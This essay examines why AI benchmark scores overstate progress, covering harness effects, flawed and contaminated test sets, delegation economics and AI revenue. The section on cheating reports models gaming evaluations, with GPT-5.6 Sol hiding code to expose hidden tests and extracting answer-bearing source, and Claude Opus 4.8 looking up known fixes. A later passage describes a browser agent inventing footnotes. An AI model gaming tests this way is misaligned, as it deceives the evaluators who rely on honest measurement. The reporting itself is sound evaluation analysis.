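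### The same model in two harnesses

Harness effects are the easiest to isolate, because testers can keep the model fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published the model's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

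| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the adapter. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

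OpenAI had complained in July about the Standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its complaint.

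Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise was 54.9 points instead of 92.1, which is still a very large gain for models released eight weeks apart.

ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of score, because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. Either would work for a year-on-year comparison, as long as both models used the same one.

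### When a model finds a way round the task

Some models raise their scores by cheating during the test. METR (2026) found this when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

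| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

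The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. The choice of scoring rule therefore makes a difference equal to about seventeen months of progress at the 113-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. It also changes Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

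METR thought Sol was probably not much beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but it means Sol's result can't also be independent evidence about the trend.

Coding tests built from old bugs have a similar weakness, because the correct fix is already on the internet. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to audit how models had reached their answers. Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The model's score fell sharply once Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. The model could have solved some of those bugs without looking up the fix, so fewer than 63% of its successes may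 have depended on doing so.

### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

Errors in a test usually push scores down. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real bug reports and runs hidden tests on the code it writes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

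That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement. This probably explains why scores fell short of the 88% that AI Digest's forecasters had expected.

Contamination was pushing the same scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, it mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, while the record had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but nobody could tell from a rise that small whether models had become better programmers.

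OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 27.4% of them broken, and human engineers found 34.1%.

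Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. These make up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other broken tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, might fail a correct solution, so a model without any special knowledge should score roughly 76%. The best score is higher, perhaps because models guessed the unstated requirements, remembered them or looked up the fix, or because the reviewers were too strict. The flaws were there from the start, so they can't explain a 57-point rise unless models also got better at getting round them. Jain's findings suggest that they did, but nobody knows how many of the 57 points came from it.

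Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems, removed 12 and released a second version on 12 June 2026. The same models then scored higher across the board, while their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Anyone who compares the 40.7% from the end of 2025 with a score on the corrected problems is therefore counting the effect of those corrections as AI progress.

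### Do companies train on the tests?

The security start-up's private test had shown little improvement from the new models of early 2025, and its founder wondered whether AI companies were cheating. High scores bring investment, staff and prestige. Nobody had faced a fraud case for training on a test and publishing the result, and the questions were public for almost every benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic quoted at their launches. He guessed that cheating explained some of the gains but not all.

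FrontierMath shows why people were suspicious of reported scores. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of its questions, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50 of them. OpenAI's announced score for o3 was also higher than Epoch's own result. But the gap could be innocent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computation, or that the scores differed because OpenAI tested 180 problems and Epoch 290.

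A Google DeepMind employee replied to the founder that the company took leaks seriously and had several safeguards against them. After an accusation the previous year, he had read the internal documents and talked to the lead engineer. He said it was difficult to keep out every test question because papers and blog posts quote them without labelling them, so some contamination was possible, but none of it was intentional. He acknowledged that Google worked to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks, and he thought that it and other companies had probably overfitted to some of them, especially the Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

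He was defending his employer and could speak only for Google. But his admission about tuning went against Google's interest, which makes it more credible than his denial. Evidence from other companies since then is mixed, and some of it is much worse than what he described.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. This proves that the models had seen some of this material in training, but not that their developers included it deliberately, since the tasks come from popular public code.

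*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has stronger evidence about base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the official answers, and even copied a spelling mistake. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

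Marking every leaked question wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This penalty is too severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On HumanEval, it lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be its real ability. But the method also misses anything a model has memorised but doesn't write out.

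The researchers also examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't limit how high or low each voice may sing. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges from the hidden tests. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned such hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An AI judge counted these mentions, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the four vocal ranges are hard to explain without some exposure to the tests.

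Even deliberately training a model on test sets may bring only limited gains. *Gaperon* (2025) tried this with a French and English model, and the benefit tailed off, apparently because the rest of the training data kept the model from memorising the tests completely.

### Scores on questions that models have not seen

If contamination explained most of the progress, models would do much worse on private or newly written questions. A reader answered the founder with an example from Kagi, a subscription search engine that says it keeps its test questions offline. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69% on them and GPT-4o 48%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. The models ranked in much the same order as on public leaderboards. AI companies could in principle have kept the questions Kagi sent to their models, but they wouldn't have received the answers. But the test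 is small. Judging from the scores, it may have only about 62 questions, so six questions would separate the two Claude models.

*GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking in each task, has a public half and a private half. Across 47 model configurations, ability on the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions. This is good evidence that scores on GIM were not inflated, but the test was new, so developers had had little time to train on it.

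*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares models' scores on older tests with their scores on paraphrases of the same questions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Xiao and Cheng first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked test questions. Those models had an average advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original wording, while models trained only on legitimate practice questions had none. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, two of the contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places in the ranking when the wording changed.

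The rankings of 47 publicly released models on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the order changed noticeably only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions. The actual advantage was 3.5 points or less in 95% of cases. But most of these models belong to the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became dominant, so the results are weak evidence about 2025 and 2026.

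Newer coding models' scores fall much more when the task itself changes. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on MaxxBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zheng, Lin and colleagues found an average drop of 31.2% on new variants of coding problems.

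These drops may overstate inflation, because a changed task may simply be harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of common sense, lowered even uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points. They could correct for this because they had uncontaminated models to compare with. Nobody has an uncontaminated version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its 15.8-point drop is closer to an upper limit on how much familiarity with the original tasks raised its score.

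Paraphrases can also fail to reveal that a model has trained on test questions. Xiao and Cheng's main method missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, because those models showed no advantage on the originals, and only newly written questions detected them.

### Ranking, direction and size

Rankings usually hold when a test is altered or corrected. Kimi led DeepSeek by 8 points on the original coding tasks and by 5.5 on the altered ones, and correcting FrontierMath left the order of the models largely unchanged. Rankings become unreliable when one model has had far more help than the others, as ERNIE did. In an extreme case, an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), a tiny model memorised 200 public science questions and scored 100% on them, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

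Even if models keep the same ranking on new questions, that ranking covers only one kind of task. Leech thinks most benchmarks are weak predictors even of how models rank in underlying capability. This is compatible with Xiao and Cheng's result, because they reworded the questions without changing the skill each one tests.

A large rise in test scores is better evidence that models improved than of how much they improved. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because models also improved on Kagi's private questions and on ARC-AGI-3 in an unchanged harness. A rise of a few points on an old public test is weaker evidence of improvement. For example, the six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified in late 2025 could have come entirely from models remembering more of the answers.

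The size of a gain is its least trustworthy part. Leech's equal quarters can't hold for every test, because contamination could account for all of that late rise on SWE-bench Verified but had no detectable effect on GIM. Applying the same discount to every score would therefore overcorrect some and leave others too high. A gain should be taken close to face value only if both models took the same version of the test in the same harness, with questions they had not seen and no way to look up the answers. Few of the scores companies publish at launch meet all these conditions.

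Even a real improvement in test scores only shows that models got better at the kind of question tested. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, is confident that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, are good at answering similar questions. Those scores don't establish whether the models can also do a scientist's job.

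## Why can a large gain in scores bring a small gain in usefulness?

Even a genuine rise in a model's test scores may bring little benefit to people who use it for work. They have to explain the task, check the result and sometimes do the work themselves after the model fails, and benchmark scores don't include that time.

### When delegation starts to pay

Take a task that a person can do by hand in 60 minutes. Prompting the model and checking its answer take 30 minutes, and if the model fails, the user still has to do the task by hand. If p is the model's chance of success, the expected time in minutes is

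30 + 60(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Expected time with the model | Time saved by a user who picks the faster method |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 minutes | 0 |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 70% | 48 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 24 minutes |

A rise in score from 30% to 50% saves the user no time, because she would do the task by hand at either score. A rise from 50% to 70% saves her 12 minutes per task.

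If a task takes H minutes by hand, and prompting and checking take C minutes, delegation saves time on average once the success rate p is greater than C/H. Here that threshold is 50%. For the user in the opening section who could check an hour's work in five minutes, it was only about 8%, so he benefited from a rise in the success rate that didn't help others. Making work easier to check can help more than a better model. At a 70% success rate, halving the 30 minutes of prompting and checking saves 15 minutes per task, while raising the success rate to 90% saves an average of 12.

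The formula holds only if the user notices every failure. If one delegated task in a hundred contains a hidden mistake that later takes up 20 hours, the expected loss is 12 minutes per task, which cancels all the time saved at 70%.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives realistic figures for this trade-off. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by models and by professionals and chose the better one. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Delegating to a model should therefore start to save time at a success rate of about 27%.

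The table shows the results for a user who tries the model once, then does the task by hand unless the model's work is better than a professional's. The last column follows from the same averages.

| Model | Win rate against professionals | Speed compared with working by hand | Time saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | −60 minutes |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 6 minutes |
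| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 44 minutes |

The win rate more than doubled from GPT-4o to o4-mini, but a professional who had sensibly ignored GPT-4o would save only six minutes by using o4-mini on a task that takes almost seven hours. The smaller rise from o4-mini to GPT-5 would save another 38 minutes.

GPT-5 finished its own part about 90 times as fast as a professional, but only 1.12 times as fast when the time for review and repair is included. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these figures from separately measured times and did not watch professionals do their jobs with each model. They note that the method may understate the speedup, because users learn to check faster and to correct their prompts. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. When experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its attempts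 catastrophic, for example for giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

The result depends heavily on what counts as success. The most common rating for GPT-5's losing attempts was "acceptable but subpar", and experts considered only about 29% of them unfit for use. For someone who accepts any usable result, GPT-5 would therefore succeed about 82% of the time. By the same formula, it would make her 2.2 times as fast and save her more than three and a half hours per task. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how two honest users of the same model could disagree sharply about its value.

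### Small failures add up over a long job

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will complete the job 82% of the time.

Suppose the hour-long task in the first example has 20 steps. Delegating it saves time on average only if the whole task succeeds more than half the time, which requires a success rate of about 96.6% per step. An improvement from 50% to 95% per step would look enormous on a benchmark but save the user no time. A further improvement to 99% would save her an average of 19 minutes.

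Real errors are not independent. An agent that fixes four-fifths of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 95% to 99%. But if it misreads the instructions at the start, every later step may be wrong for the same reason.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work, shows that failures can be far from independent. Bankers, consultants and lawyers recruited for the benchmark built 33 simulated projects, each with ordinary office software and an average of 166 files. They then wrote 480 tasks that could take a professional like them an hour or two. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on a checklist, which usually has about four.

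Each model attempted every task eight times. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 24.0% of its attempts. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, the model would have solved 89% of the tasks at least once and almost none all eight times. It actually solved 36.7% at least once and 13.4% every time. So a user could safely delegate about 13% of the tasks, while the model failed every attempt at 63% and had mixed results on the other 23%.

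Trying again therefore helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated that allowing repeated attempts raised the speed of working with GPT-5 from 1.12 to 1.39 times that of working by hand. Their calculation applies the average win rate to every new attempt, so it is probably too optimistic if models tend to keep failing the same tasks.

Newer models were still inconsistent. When Mercor (2026), the company behind APEX-Agents, revised the benchmark in September, it found an even wider gap between the tasks a model solved once and the tasks it solved every time. Some models untangled a set of messy messages on one attempt but did not look for the necessary figures on another. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the top models, passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts.

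### The difference between 50% and 80%

A time horizon at 50% success says little to a user who needs the model to succeed more often. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success on a task of t minutes would be

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be 0.32 times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes by METR's corrected figures, so its 80% horizon should be 94 minutes. It must actually be shorter, since the longest 80% horizon of any model was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

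The gap was clearer for Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which would imply an 80% horizon of at least five hours, but the measured 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. So length is only part of what makes a task hard. Models also fail some short tasks, so they reach 80% reliability only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon.

If prompting and checking take half as long as doing the work by hand, Mythos Preview would save no time on a task at its 50% horizon and about 56 minutes on a task at its 80% horizon. Checking long work often takes a smaller share of the time than that. In the GDPval figures, prompting and checking take 27% as long as doing the work by hand, which would make even a task at the 50% horizon worth delegating.

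### Scores on tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, such as a product animation or an architectural floor plan. Most came from people who had already done the work for clients on Upwork. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

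At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Other agents submitted eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, and houses that changed appearance between views. Newer models generally did better than older ones when evaluators compared two agents directly, but a client would still have rejected nearly all of their work.

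| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score at launch | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Freelance projects, mostly design and multimedia | 29 hours | 2.5% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 47.6% | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 24.0% | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

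The GDPval scores count ties with the professional as successes. The APEX-Agents scores don't show how much models improved, because the test changed. Mercor once listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as the leader with 49.6%, but later announced a new leader with 43.5% in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, which could not happen on an unchanged scale. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) records a revision on 16 July that added sources of financial data, and Mercor made a larger revision in September. The 82.4% score comes from an undated Mercor leaderboard that doesn't identify the version of the test.

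Another reason to be careful with APEX-Agents is that developers could easily prepare models for this kind of task, even without training on the actual questions. All 480 original tasks are public, along with their checklists and model answers, and Mercor also sells training data to AI developers. RLI is better protected because its creators keep 230 of the 240 projects private.

The RLI record rose more than sixfold in about nine months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the improvement came from the harness. Early agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a separate "critic" agent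 that inspected the work and sent it back for revision.

Even a 15.8% success rate might not save a client money. If an agent has that chance of completing a project for which a freelancer would charge $632.60, an attempt is worth about $100 on average, before counting the client's time to check it. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit. But an attempt may also be worth less than $100, because agents tended to succeed on cheaper projects when the benchmark launched. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects then but earned only 1.2% of their total value.

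The RLI results also show that a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide for other kinds of work, such as music or design. Models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

### What a test leaves out of a job

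Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed all three benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with greater real usefulness, but mainly for delegating separate tasks. Every test gives the agent one fixed set of instructions and grades the result, whereas people at work ask what the client really wants, show a draft and revise their work based on the reaction.

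GDPval and RLI also supply only the files the task needs. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer, but office workers usually have much messier files. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and unrelated projects, so the agent has to find what it needs. But Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic this clutter is, and none of the tests require an agent to know a company's wider policies or strategy.

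To test how much clear instructions help, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. A user can avoid this by writing longer instructions, but the time she spends writing them reduces the time she saves by delegating.

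Automatic grading can make progress look larger than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and adjusted it until its average score for four older models matched the human verdict of about 3%. It then used the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's scores rose by about 15 points, while people's scores rose by three to five, though the judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center thinks the judge failed because checking the work properly requires skill with professional software, which the models doing the work also lack. For instance, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but opening the 3D file showed that the 3D model was crude and untextured.

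A program can run hidden tests on code, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it will be easy to change later. Code that passes every test may still need an hour of repairs before they accept it.

Even if AI succeeded at all of these tasks, much of the working week would be unchanged. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. If AI did the core work twice as fast, it would save them about 24% of their hours, and even if it did that work instantly, 53% of their hours would remain if nothing else changed. AI can also help with messages and administration, but the benchmark scores don't measure how much.

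Brand and Burnham conclude that top scores would change these professions the way coding agents changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Checking time could then become the main limit on how much they gain.

### One researcher's own tasks

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, who helped to develop the method behind the ECI, describes the results of trying AI on three tasks that he or his colleagues there had done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, roughly what he could spare in normal work, and counted a result as a success only if he would use it himself.

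Ho first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. He guessed that a person familiar with the model would need several days. Claude quickly produced a website that ran and looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing. The website was unusable, but it would have passed a test that checked only whether the page loaded.

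Ho then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for one of his published articles, which analysed AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025, and asked it to write the article. The draft omitted some of the survey questions and explained the forecasters' mistakes with unsupported claims. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier.

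For the last task, he wanted an agent to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter platform Substack, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent that needs this much supervision saves its user no time, even if it eventually finishes.

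The failure at copying and pasting is less strange given METR's finding, which Ho cites, that time horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. A five-hour headline horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes.

| Task | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which he gives even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
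| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article easier than building a website, but he expects AI to take longer to learn to write articles, because AI developers can measure success in code more easily and earn more from it. His trial covers one person's work and the models of early 2026, and he chose tasks that he expected to be hard for AI, so the results can't give an average for office work. The trial does include work that benchmarks usually omit, such as writing forty comments on a draft that he then threw away.

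### Do models need to learn on the job?

A human colleague would remember many of Ho's forty comments when writing the next article, so each new article would take Ho less time to explain and check. Claude would start each one without those comments unless Ho included them in its instructions.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built a broader argument on this difference in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies spend heavily on teaching models particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, while people don't need special training for every program they might use. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

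Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model to solve. He thinks this misses the point, because it isn't worth building one training process for the way her laboratory prepares slides and another for her next small task, when a person could learn both from a few explanations. Most jobs involve many such tasks, and they differ between companies and even from day to day.

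Patel also rejects an explanation close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, that AI has spread slowly outside coding because organisations are slow to change. He argues that companies hire skilled people all the time, and that these people soon become productive. A model with the same abilities should be even easier to take on, since it could read a company's messages in minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself. He concludes that models still lack abilities that employers need.

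Patel weakens his own dilemma by accepting that it can make sense for developers to teach a common skill once, instead of letting every copy of a model learn it separately. Companies might therefore pay for training in browsers and spreadsheets even if they expected models to learn on the job soon. The training budgets are better evidence of what today's models can't do than of how long those limits will last.

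An unsigned reply under the essay suggests two ways round the problem. A model might keep notes and reread them to learn enough during a job, without any change to its training. Or thousands of copies could pool their experience and organise new training whenever they found a common weakness. Even if they needed a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, they might still learn it sooner. But the reply concedes that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel.

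In February 2026, Brand and Burnham wrote that programmers had seen coding agents speed up parts of their work within a few months. This doesn't refute Patel, who had explicitly made an exception for coding. It gives some support to his claim that companies adopt capable tools quickly, although programmers are unusually willing to try new software.

Coding agents show that a model can be very useful without learning the way an employee does. Much of what a new programmer needs to know is already in the code, its documentation and the record of past changes. An agent can read these at the start of each job and run the program to find out whether its changes work. A lawyer's sense of which risks a particular client will accept is less likely to be written down, and no program can check it.

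The same agents have since made progress outside software. The Center for AI Safety used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for its latest RLI tests and gave them the ability to operate ordinary applications. But the benchmark excludes tutoring, project management and other work with clients or a team. An agent could therefore do well on RLI without the kind of learning Patel considers essential.

### When a small gain matters a great deal

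Usefulness can also rise faster than scores. In the first example, improving from 49% to 55% takes the model past the point where delegating starts to save time. The saving is only three minutes per task, but it gives a user who had been doing everything by hand a reason to start delegating. With practice, she may write better instructions and check results faster, which lowers the success rate at which delegating other tasks saves time.

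Something similar probably happened to the programmers who objected to Leech's verdict on 2025, and to the security start-up that noticed little improvement until Claude Opus 4.5. We can't tell from their accounts exactly where the threshold was, because a company may, for example, change its own software at the same time as the model.

Across many different tasks, these sudden changes average out. Imagine a large number of hour-long tasks for which the cost of prompting and checking is spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes, and a model with the same chance of success, p, on all of them. Delegation pays for a share p of the tasks and saves an average of 30p minutes on each of those. The average saving over all the tasks is therefore

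p × 30p = 30p² minutes

At 30% this is 2.7 minutes per task, at 50% it is 7.5, and at 70% it is 14.7. The rise from 30% to 50% adds 4.8 minutes, and the rise from 50% to 70% adds 7.2. Equal gains in the score become more valuable as the model improves, because each gain helps with all the tasks already worth delegating and makes more tasks worth delegating.

People with easy tasks may notice none of this. If a model's success rate on their tasks rises from 98% to 99.5%, the expected time in the original example falls only from 31.2 minutes to 30.3. Someone who uses a chatbot to reword emails or suggest recipes has even less reason to notice, since the old version rarely failed and its failures hardly mattered. The new model may be far better at research mathematics, but that doesn't help someone who never uses it for mathematics.

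That small improvement could still be valuable if it lets the user stop checking. Suppose checking takes 25 of the 30 minutes. Skipping it saves time on average if the chance of failure multiplied by the time lost to an unnoticed failure is less than 25 minutes. That limits the time lost per unnoticed failure to about 21 hours at a 98% success rate and 83 hours at 99.5%. If mistakes take 40 hours to fix, the extra 1.5 points would make it sensible to drop the check, saving an average of about 13 minutes per task after allowing for the occasional failure.

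## Did revenue, adoption and output rise with the scores?

Economic figures are another way to judge a year of AI progress. Revenue shows what customers will pay, and adoption surveys show how many people or firms use AI at all. Output and profit come closer to showing what those users gain. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies' sales multiplied and more firms used their products, but most executives saw little effect on their own firms' results.

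### What customers paid

Anthropic's revenue figures are the most reliable because the company had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. They show booked sales rather than run rates. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The company then reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter.

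OpenAI is still private, so outsiders rely on executives' statements and leaks for its revenue figures. A person familiar with the matter put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Latest | Source of the latest figure |
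|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's run rate | $6 billion | Over $20 billion | About $50 billion (end of November 2026) | Press report |
| Anthropic's booked revenue | $386 million | $4.59 billion | $33.2 billion (January to September 2026) | Company accounts |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 300 million (December) | 800 million (October) | About 1.2 billion (November 2026) | Press reports of an investor presentation |

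OpenAI's finance chief gave the run rates for 2024 and 2025, and Altman gave the user counts for those years.

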